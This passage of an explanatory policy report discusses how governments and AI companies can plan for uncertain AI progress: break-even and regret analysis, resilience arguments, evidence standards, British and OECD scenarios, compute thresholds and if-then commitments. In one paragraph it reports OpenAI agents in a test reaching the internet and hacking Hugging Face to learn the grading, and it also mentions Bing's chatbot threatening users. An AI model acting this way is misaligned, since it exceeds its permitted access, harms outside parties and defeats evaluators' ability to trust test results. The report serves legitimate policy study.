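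Someone who wants to prepare for a merely possible capability must explain how it would come about. Once continuing a trend would produce that capability, anyone who does not want to prepare must instead explain what would prevent it. A feeling that progress has been too fast to last is not enough, but sometimes there is a good explanation. An engineer in 1960 could have pointed to drag as the reason airliners would not keep getting faster, and Lohn and Musser could show when continuing OpenAI's 2018 compute trend would become absurdly expensive.

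A plausible capability can still be improbable. Suppose it requires three independent trends to continue, and each has a 70% chance of continuing. The chance that all three continue is 0.7³, or about 34%.

### A capability that is new in kind

The standard works best when the new capability is a longer or harder version of something AI systems already do. It is harder to apply to AI systems that run AI research without people. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI systems will start improving themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. Several trends point in this direction, including longer time horizons and the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic. But no system has run a research programme alone, so there is no record of that ability to extrapolate from.

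*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When the researchers tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers still take the possibility of AI self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for early signs of it.

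A planner can split such a capability into parts. AI research, for example, involves writing code, running experiments, choosing worthwhile questions and judging what the results mean. The first two are on measured trends, so a sceptic needs a reason to think AI will not become able to do them. For the other two, the trends alone show only that they are possible. A forecast that AI will do all four is no better supported than the forecast for the least certain one.

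AI may later gain the parts of a capability that it now lacks. Original ideas also seemed beyond any measured trend until AI recently solved famous open problems in mathematics. A missing trend is therefore a reason to give a wide range of dates rather than rule the capability out. It also supports cheap preparations, starting with tests of the parts that nobody has measured well.

### The break-even probability

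How probable a capability must be before preparation pays depends on the measure. Take an invented example in which a government worries that AI systems will become able to attack hospital software without human help. If they do, the attacks will cause a loss of 50. Repairing the software now would cost 1 and prevent 30 of that loss. The remaining 20 is lost either way, so it does not affect the decision. On average, the repairs pay if

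probability × 30 > 1

which means a probability above 1/30, or about 3%.

Suppose the government instead keeps the most capable AI systems off the market. This also prevents 30 of the loss, but hospitals go without the systems' help with diagnosis and paperwork, so the total cost is 10. The break-even probability is now 10/30, or 33%.

People can therefore agree about the decision even if they disagree about the probability. If one official put the chance of the hospital attacks at 8% and another at 20%, both would pay for the repairs and reject the restriction.

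### The price of waiting

A measure that takes years to build should be started before the capability arrives, because delay reduces the loss it can prevent. Suppose the hospital repairs take three years and the attacks would begin in two. The loss of 50 is spread evenly over the five years after the attacks begin, at 10 a year, and finished repairs would prevent 6 of each year's loss. If the government starts today, it finishes one year after the attacks begin and prevents 24. If it starts when the attacks begin, it finishes three years after that and prevents 12.

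Waiting also has an advantage, because a government that waits pays nothing if the capability never arrives. If the probability of arrival is p, the two choices have these average values:

start now: 24p − 1

wait: p × (12 − 1) = 11p

Starting now is better if p is above 1/13, or about 8%. If the measure costs 10, the threshold is 45%. Both thresholds are higher than in the simple example, partly because the measure is late and partly because the alternative is to act later rather than do nothing.

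This is a reason to divide a measure into stages. The government can start with work that is slow but cheap, such as listing what software each hospital runs and recruiting people who can repair it, and leave the expensive work until it knows more. In a report published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to jobs. Governments can wait for measurable job losses before they spend heavily on displaced workers, but retraining programmes and benefit systems take years of legislation and administration, so work on those has to start earlier.

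Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready by then, even if work began now. They conclude that governments should begin at once and prioritize measures they can carry out quickly.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, the parties may not agree on whether the probability is above or below a break-even point. They can instead compare policies by regret, which *Robust decision-making* (2025), a set of lecture slides, defines as the loss from choosing incorrectly. Regret equals the loss under the chosen policy minus the loss under the policy that would have been best in the future that came about.

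The table extends the hospital example to three futures. Without preparation, the attacks cause no loss if AI progress is slow, a loss of 20 if it continues at its present rate and 50 if it is fast. Repairs cost 1 and prevent 60% of the loss. A restriction stricter than the earlier one costs 10 and prevents 90%. Each cell gives the total loss, including the cost of the policy, with the regret in brackets.

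| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (11) | 50 (35) | 35 |
| Repair | 1 (1) | 9 (0) | 21 (6) | 6 |
| Restrict | 10 (10) | 12 (3) | 15 (0) | 10 |

Each policy is the best choice in one future. Repair has the smallest worst-case regret, so a planner who wants to avoid a large mistake would choose it without assigning probabilities.

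The result still depends on the estimated costs. If restriction cost less than 8, its largest regret would be smaller than that of repair, and the rule would select it instead. Much of the dispute between supporters and opponents of restricting AI is about this cost, because the benefits that a restriction prevents are hard to count. The result also depends on the choice of futures. If the analyst makes the loss under fast progress 500 instead of 50, repair has a regret of 141 in that future, and the rule selects restriction by a wide margin. A planner who refuses to say how likely each future is gives the most extreme one a great deal of influence.

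Robust decision making is a more thorough version of this comparison. Lempert and Popper write that it emerged at RAND in the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's transition to market economies. They call an action robust if it meets the decision makers' goals reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever future comes. A robust action need not be the best choice in any single future.

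The method can test a policy against many more than three futures. Lempert describes running a computer model thousands or even millions of times, each with different assumptions, to find the conditions under which a proposed policy fails. Planners can then change the policy and test it again. In the hospital example, they might find that repairs fail mainly when progress is fast and the work finishes late. They could then repair the most exposed hospitals first, without having to settle how fast AI will progress.

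One of Lempert's examples is a regional transport plan for Sacramento, California, where planners can model traffic and emissions in some detail. AI policy has no comparably tested model of how a capability leads to harm. A million runs of a poor model would mostly repeat its mistakes, so for now AI planners will find the method more useful for finding a plan's weak points than for ranking plans precisely.

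### The asymmetry of costs

A common argument for early preparation is that preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both mistakes. If AI that can do most economically valuable work arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulators may have to improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway.

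The opposing argument is that too much caution does harm that is easy to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems. Poorly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage the release of open models and cripple AI tools that defenders need. They can also deter research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. This harm is spread across many people and appears late, whereas an AI disaster would be vivid and people would know whom to blame.

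Sarma and colleagues add that the asymmetry argument, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of precaution. Under the break-even formula, if a measure costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 30 million instead of 30, it breaks even at a probability of one in three million. Nobody can tell such a probability from zero, so anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can defend any measure against it.

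The plausibility standard provides some protection because, before anyone multiplies probabilities by losses, it excludes catastrophes that no measured trend leads to. Planners should also apply the calculation to each addition to a budget instead of to the whole. If the first unit of spending prevents a loss of 30 units, the second prevents 3 and the third prevents 0.3, the break-even probabilities are about 3%, 33% and more than 100%, so the third unit would be wasted even if the catastrophe were certain. Preparation can also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance if a restriction delays an AI system that would have helped to stop a pandemic.

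Governments must still decide what to do when the possible loss is enormous, a trend leads towards it and the only effective measure is expensive. Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful in many futures, which is sound advice in most cases. They also accept some measures that make sense only if AI advances soon, provided that governments say so openly and review them as evidence arrives. For dangerous capabilities, they think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would do much more harm than building testing facilities too early.

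They also rank the signals that planners might rely on.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | Capability needs compute but also needs other things |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are a biased sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if training methods change |
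| Specific dates for human-level AI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how quickly AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it has predicted outcomes. Investment can therefore rank high even though it is the driver least likely to last. It is good evidence of what investors believe now, but weaker evidence of what they will pay for in 2029. The high rating for forecast dates moving earlier is more doubtful because the forecasts were not fully independent of each other. The low rating for specific dates only slightly weakens the sixth premise, which requires only a range of dates that overlaps with the time a measure takes to build.

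### Resilience instead of forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of basing AI policy on speculative forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argued that policy should centre on resilience, meaning acting now to improve society's ability to cope with unexpected developments later.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like the hospital example because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. As in Knight's cases of uncertainty, there is no group of similar past events to count and no precise model from which to calculate the odds. Estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and a restriction might even make a catastrophe more likely. They also object on moral grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's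 freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The break-even method partly addresses the first objection, because a planner needs to know only whether the probability is above 3%. It doesn't work when the planner doesn't know whether a policy would help or harm, since the 30 in the formula could then be negative.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three contain measures that they expect to help whatever happens with AI:

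- protecting institutions such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building technical expertise in government and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be more open;
- developing early warning systems and defences against identified risks, and protecting whistleblowers.

The fourth group includes promoting open models and competition between developers. These measures would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them cautiously. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or export controls. They consider it unenforceable because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, and warn that it would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

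The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's category of speculative risk makes no sense. Narayanan and Kapoor had called a risk speculative if research might still show that it was zero, and had given nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk. But on the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. In another exchange, skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. If such disagreement does not stop governments from preparing for nuclear war, it should not stop them from preparing for AI.

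The reply also cites the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a debate between "growthers", who extrapolated the rise in cases, and "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely but could not always say why. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project concludes that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of safety. COVID-19 shows why it matters whether sceptics can name the obstacle that will stop a trend, but one well-chosen case cannot show that extrapolators are usually right. The reply itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing.

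The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project supports openness requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and regards Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies. They disagree most about whether AI will enter the loop of self-improvement that the AI Futures Project expects within ten years. On policy, they differ over nonproliferation. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely would leave governments better able to respond to a shock. It asks whether a government could more easily tighten financial sanctions on terrorists in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

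Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed part of their position. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now think it plausible, though not certain, that better agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and they consider the evidence strong enough to warrant urgent action.

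This is close to the sixth premise, applied to one well-defined danger. They still prefer specific defences to general limits on AI, and they think recent events support their view that dangerous behaviour becomes visible before it can do serious harm. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) states explicitly that he considers the normal-technology framework correct unless a discontinuity such as self-improving AI occurs. In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and that resilience "must become central". Their case for resilience therefore no longer depends on expecting AI capabilities to improve slowly.

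### What counts as enough evidence

People also disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that policymakers should make major commitments only when the evidence for the risks meets a high standard.

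Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead. Nine successful missions had made engineers less attentive to warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

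Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence to how the tobacco industry used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation in the 1960s. They point out that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed links to companies. Their article should have told readers about those links, but they do not make its argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information. They list fifteen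 process measures and found in February 2025 that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States all had room to adopt more of them.

The break-even example leads to a similar conclusion. A reporting duty is more like the repairs that cost 1, and a ban is more like the restriction that costs 10, so a government can reasonably demand much stronger evidence for the ban. This is compatible with the position Bommasani and his colleagues took in 2024, when they asked for a high standard only where policy commits a government heavily. Bommasani and many of the same researchers now want governments to help gather evidence faster through testing before release, public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers.

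Casper and colleagues are less convincing on the burden of compliance. They call the risk of a little unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which may be true of registering a model but is harder to believe of all fifteen measures together. They answer that the largest developers have already promised to take the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments, but small companies have made no such promise and have fewer staff to do the work. They also respond to the fear that the documents will lead to stricter rules later, saying this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive.

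Demanding observed harm can also keep researchers from looking for it. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on the ozone layer. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction led people to check. The trial that gave novices AI models in a biology laboratory similarly began with a worry based on test scores. Governments would not have had the trial's measurement if researchers had waited for an attack.

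## How governments and companies use the projections

Few institutions plan from a single projected number. The British government and the OECD have built scenarios around the AI trend. Lawmakers in Europe and California have based legal rules on training compute, one of the drivers of that trend. Some AI companies have promised to take certain precautions when AI reaches a stated capability. Each of these methods can fail if AI advances faster than the method's designers expected.

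### Five British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* so that British ministries could test their plans against the same set of futures. The office started from six critical uncertainties, meaning factors that will strongly affect the outcome but nobody can predict well: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many workers it displaces and how far countries cooperate. The office gave each one a scale from 1 to 5, with the ends marking the most extreme outcomes it considered plausible for 2030.

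Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and the office relies on expert judgement more than calculation to choose futures from among them. For its first set, in 2023, it took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the office merged two of those five, rewrote the others and added a new one.

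AI progress slows in two of the scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. Scenarios with equally capable AI can still differ greatly. Security measures contain most of the harm in Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier, where AI is no more capable, freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best ones and attackers generally outpace defenders.

Officials stress test a policy by asking how it would perform in each scenario and what they would have to change. In a hypothetical plan, AI systems would draft all hospital discharge letters by 2029. A doctor would approve each letter, and the hospitals would rent the model from an American company.

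| Scenario | AI progress | What could happen to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | The model is good enough, but public opposition discourages hospitals from using it |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Cheap downloadable models could do the job, but patient records need much better protection |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | The plan works roughly as intended |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | The letters are good, but hospitals depend on a foreign supplier and have little bargaining power |
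| Take-Off | Takes off | Doctors approve letters that they no longer really check |

Officials who go through all five scenarios can see which weaknesses recur. Hospitals tied to one supplier would miss a cheaper option in Open Frontier, and in Transformation Economy the supplier could raise its price. A contract that lets them change models would therefore be useful whether progress slows or continues.

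In backcasting, officials describe the future they want, then work backward to find what would have to happen first and how early it would have to start. For example, if doctors are to rely on AI-drafted letters in 2029, hospitals need a trial in 2028. Before the trial, somebody has to settle who is liable for errors in the letters, so work on the liability rules would have to begin in 2027 at the latest.

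The office also recommends testing plans against shocks, including the failure of policies that everyone expects to work. For example, it says the safety checks agreed between governments and leading AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system on every possible use.

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that ministries can add a policy and see what difference it makes. Readers can easily forget this and take the scenarios for forecasts, as many people did with the International Energy Agency's solar projections, which also assumed little change in policy.

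### The health department's baseline

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It treated high AI capability as a baseline instead of an uncertainty, and saw the strategic question for health care as how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended each further into the future.

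The department then rewrote the other uncertainties to fit health care. Access came to mean whether the system has the infrastructure to run AI at scale, and global cooperation came to mean largely whether Britain builds its AI or buys it. Officials interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector, then revised the scenarios based on common themes in the transcripts.

This applies the fifth premise, because the department planned for a capability that continued growth would make plausible, without first agreeing on how likely it was. Officials can instead spend their time on matters a health ministry controls, such as procurement and training.

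The disadvantage is that the department dropped the scenarios in which preparation is most likely to be wasted. This is like comparing policies by regret but leaving out slow progress, the case where waiting does best. In Slow Burn, one of the dropped scenarios, public opposition also keeps AI out of some uses in health care, a problem that better models might not solve. The Government Office for Science warns that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption if legal, cultural or organisational barriers persist. The department kept adoption as an uncertainty, but it designed none of its three scenarios around capable AI that hospitals decline to use.

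### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The first set of scenarios appeared as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The new publication compares each old scenario with the most similar new one and explains the differences.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption score lowered from 2 to 1; more attention to new uses for existing systems |
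| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1, so that progress now slows |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety lowered from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario, with very capable AI and many new jobs |

The scores are hard to compare across the two sets because the scale has changed. A capability score of 1 in the new set still means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026. The office came closest to judging the old set when it explained why it replaced AI Disappoints. It said AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

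Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its Western rivals, and American policy moved from safety towards growth. Despite these changes, the office found that its five original uncertainties still covered the main questions, and it made only small adjustments, such as separating job losses from adoption. Its range of answers to those questions held up much less well.

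Nobody can say how accurate the 2023 scenarios were, because they had no probabilities and were not meant as forecasts. If a few dated forecasts were published alongside each set of scenarios, those forecasts could be graded at the next revision.

### How closely the scenarios follow the trend

The OECD working paper by Hobbs and colleagues covers AI capability but not its social effects. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each, the paper rates AI on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, on a five-level scale where 5 is roughly human performance. AI was at level 2 or 3 on all nine in late 2024. By 2030 it would still be at those levels if progress stalled, and it would be at 5 on seven of the nine if progress accelerated.

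Hobbs and colleagues also attached an extrapolation to each scenario. For software tasks, they started from a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes that doubled every seven months, and then varied the doubling time.

| Scenario | Assumption | Time horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then no growth | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
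| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so its days are 24 hours long. A horizon of 24 days is therefore about 580 hours, or more than fourteen working weeks. A minister who read it as 24 working days would expect AI to manage projects of only about five weeks.

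The paper repeats the calculation for six other kinds of task, in which AI's abilities start from very different levels and grow at different speeds. If progress continues, by 2030 AI would go from computer tasks that take a person less than two minutes to ones that take more than a month. The time self-driving cars can drive without human intervention has doubled only every 20 months, and would grow from about an hour and a half to one day. A ministry of transport and a ministry of finance should therefore plan from different trends.

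The arrival date in the accelerating scenario depends heavily on the assumed rate of acceleration. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less time, an unlimited number of doublings fit into 70 months (7 divided by 0.1), and the curve becomes vertical in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues concede that the 10% is fairly arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

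The paper uses these extrapolations to supplement its scenarios, which are based mainly on published research and expert interviews. The extrapolations stop at one month because the paper considers the time horizon no longer a useful measure beyond that. The experts consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, and the paper gives no probabilities.

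The best AI systems soon appeared to pass the lower end of the range. The paper used evidence up to October 2025. When it came out in February 2026, the best systems already had a horizon of about 12 hours, three times the level in the stalling scenario for 2030. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, was above the scenario's four. Part of the rise came from METR's new set of tasks, which increased its estimate for GPT-5 by about half. Adjusted for that change, the stalling scenario would end at about seven hours. By November 2026 the best models were completing tasks of about a working week, close to the 48 hours that the OECD had projected for 2030 if progress slowed. Progress could still stall, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a plateau that begins in 2027, but for software it would now stall at a much higher level.

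AI keeps improving in all of the British scenarios. Even in the slowest, AI systems end up able to complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. In the middle scenario, they can do tasks that would take a month or longer, and if progress accelerates sharply, they can pursue goals over any length of time.

These descriptions are also cautious for software. At the slower of METR's two rates, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 6,000 hours by the end of 2030, or roughly three years of one person's work. The horizon at 80% reliability would be about a fifth of that, still more than six months of work. In both slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028, but on METR's slower trend AI would already be completing four-week tasks half the time by February 2028.

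The Government Office for Science combined METR's data with other evidence and expert judgement, because the data cover only work whose results are easy to check. That is a good reason to be cautious when projecting AI's abilities in strategy or negotiation, but a weaker one for software, which METR measures. A ministry that uses the Slow Burn scenario as its low case for cyber defence should therefore assume more capable AI than the scenario describes.

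### Why laws count training compute

Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models a frontier AI law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough that it could affect the whole European market. The developer then has to test the model for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

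Compute has a practical advantage over any test of what a model can do, because the developer knows the figure before training starts. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has already calculated how many operations it will use. The EU relies on this when it requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its compute threshold. Auditors can also check the figure against chip and electricity records, and a university group cannot cross the threshold by accident.

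The legal argument depends on the third and fourth premises. Legislators who set a compute threshold assume that more compute generally means more capability, and they have to guess how soon ordinary models will reach the threshold.

### How many models will cross the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) tries to answer that last question. The calculation has three steps.

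It first projects the compute used in each year's largest training run from investment in chips, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one as they were in the past, when a few used nearly as much compute and many used far less. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release each year, draws that many from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

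The number of covered models rises quickly because the threshold is fixed while training compute grows across the whole distribution of models. If the year's largest training run is exactly at the threshold, only one model reaches it, but if that run uses 100 times the threshold, every model trained with at least 1% of its compute is covered.

The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. The projection, made three months later, has three cases.

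| Case | Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the conservative case, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction, and only about three models a year come close in size to the largest training run. The number of covered models still rises sixfold between 2027 and 2030, because developers keep releasing models at a scale that was once exceptional. A regulator can therefore expect many more covered models even if the largest training runs stop growing.

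The researchers checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all these training runs. The first version of the median and aggressive cases needed more than it could supply, so they lowered the investment in both. They also asked 13 of Epoch AI's staff for forecasts, which were close to the chosen figures, although colleagues at one institute are not an independent check.

The true numbers are likely to be higher. The projection covers only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP and counted only 156 of them as notable. Epoch AI also counts all the versions built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one, though R1 reasons much better and a regulator might want to examine it separately.

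### Which way the line should move

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Rising algorithmic efficiency, however, is a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with a third as much compute a year later. The new model would fall below California's threshold despite being as capable as the one the law was written to cover. After about two years, an equally capable model would also fall below the European threshold.

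A legislator who wants to keep the compute threshold up to date therefore has to decide what it is for. The table starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with the compute used in the largest training runs growing by a factor of 4.6 each year, as in Epoch AI's median case, and efficiency tripling each year.

| Years later | Line that keeps pace with the largest models | Line that keeps catching the same capability |
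|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,600. The threshold should rise if its purpose is to monitor the most advanced models, whose abilities are new and not yet understood. It should fall if its purpose is to control a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, because that danger does not shrink when better models appear. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ serves neither purpose for long, because it covers more and more models that are far from the frontier and misses models that were trained with less compute but have the capability that worried legislators.

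The case for still using a fixed threshold is that it is simple, predictable and meant only as a first filter. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold does not pose one. Covering too many models does little harm if the duties are light, but more if each model needs a thorough examination and the regulator has only enough specialists for ten.

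Someone has to decide when to move a compute threshold and how far. The Commission can change the European threshold without new legislation, and SB 53 requires a California agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. Raising a threshold would be fairly easy, but lowering it as fast as efficiency improves would soon cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless, because compute alone is not enough to tell which models are good at biology.

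Regulators could instead test models for dangerous capabilities and base the duties on the results. Testing comes closest to measuring what they care about, but the results arrive only after training, and a poor test can miss an ability that users later discover. Regulators could also regulate developers above a certain size, whatever their models' compute. That rule would still work if training became more efficient, and it would cover companies' internal work as well as their products, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

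Compute is most useful as an early sign that a model needs testing, and regulators can then use the test results to decide how strict the duties should be. A regulator that relies on compute alone will have to keep adjusting for gains in efficiency, the driver of progress that researchers measure least precisely. Bengio and colleagues allow for efficiency gains of two to six times a year. At those rates, a compute threshold cut to a tenth of its original level would stop catching models with the original capability after 1.3 to 3.3 years.

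### If-then commitments

Test results can also trigger action. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if AI reaches a stated capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until safeguards reliably block such help.

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on a promise to add protections once it does. Those who think it is decades away expect to pay nothing for a long time, while those who expect it next year also expect the protections next year. The promise also postpones expensive measures until they are needed, which makes it attractive under deep uncertainty.

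A trigger works only if somebody has to act on it. Sarma and colleagues warn in their RAND report that past AI milestones did not change policy by themselves. For example, forecasters had discussed an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad for years, but its arrival obliged no one to act. A useful commitment therefore specifies what will be measured, who will measure it and what action will follow.

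A company that starts building a safeguard only when a model reaches the capability that requires it will finish late. The company can instead set the trigger for starting work at a weaker capability that should appear earlier, or build the safeguard before any trigger is reached.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company prepared early for a threat it might face. The company already paid outsiders who found jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it reasoned that it might one day face more sophisticated attackers than these outsiders could imitate, including groups backed by governments. It set a goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders together. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding, because this was a research problem. It reported reaching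 the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results on its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic judged its own success, but others could hold it to the date and standard it had set.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks as its models improve. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of the policy's triggers because of models it had not yet built. Anthropic describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" and can change the triggers it has to follow. It revised the policy three times between late April and early July 2026.

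The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet it with a single model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this.

The company also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. It has to compare the pace with both the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI and the progress it would expect now without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, since extra staff or chips could also produce one. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

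Anthropic disclosed its decision in the filings for its public share offering. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. On 9 November it had said that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

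The main reason to act on a forecast is that measurements arrive late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles in January, the scores make this clear in April, and new safeguards take six months to build. A company that waits for the scores will have its safeguards in October. By then, its models will have improved as much in nine months as they would have in eighteen at the old pace. If the company had acted on a correct forecast the previous July, it would have had the safeguards in January. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had probably already doubled makes such a forecast reasonable, though not certain.

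### The risks of acting on an expectation

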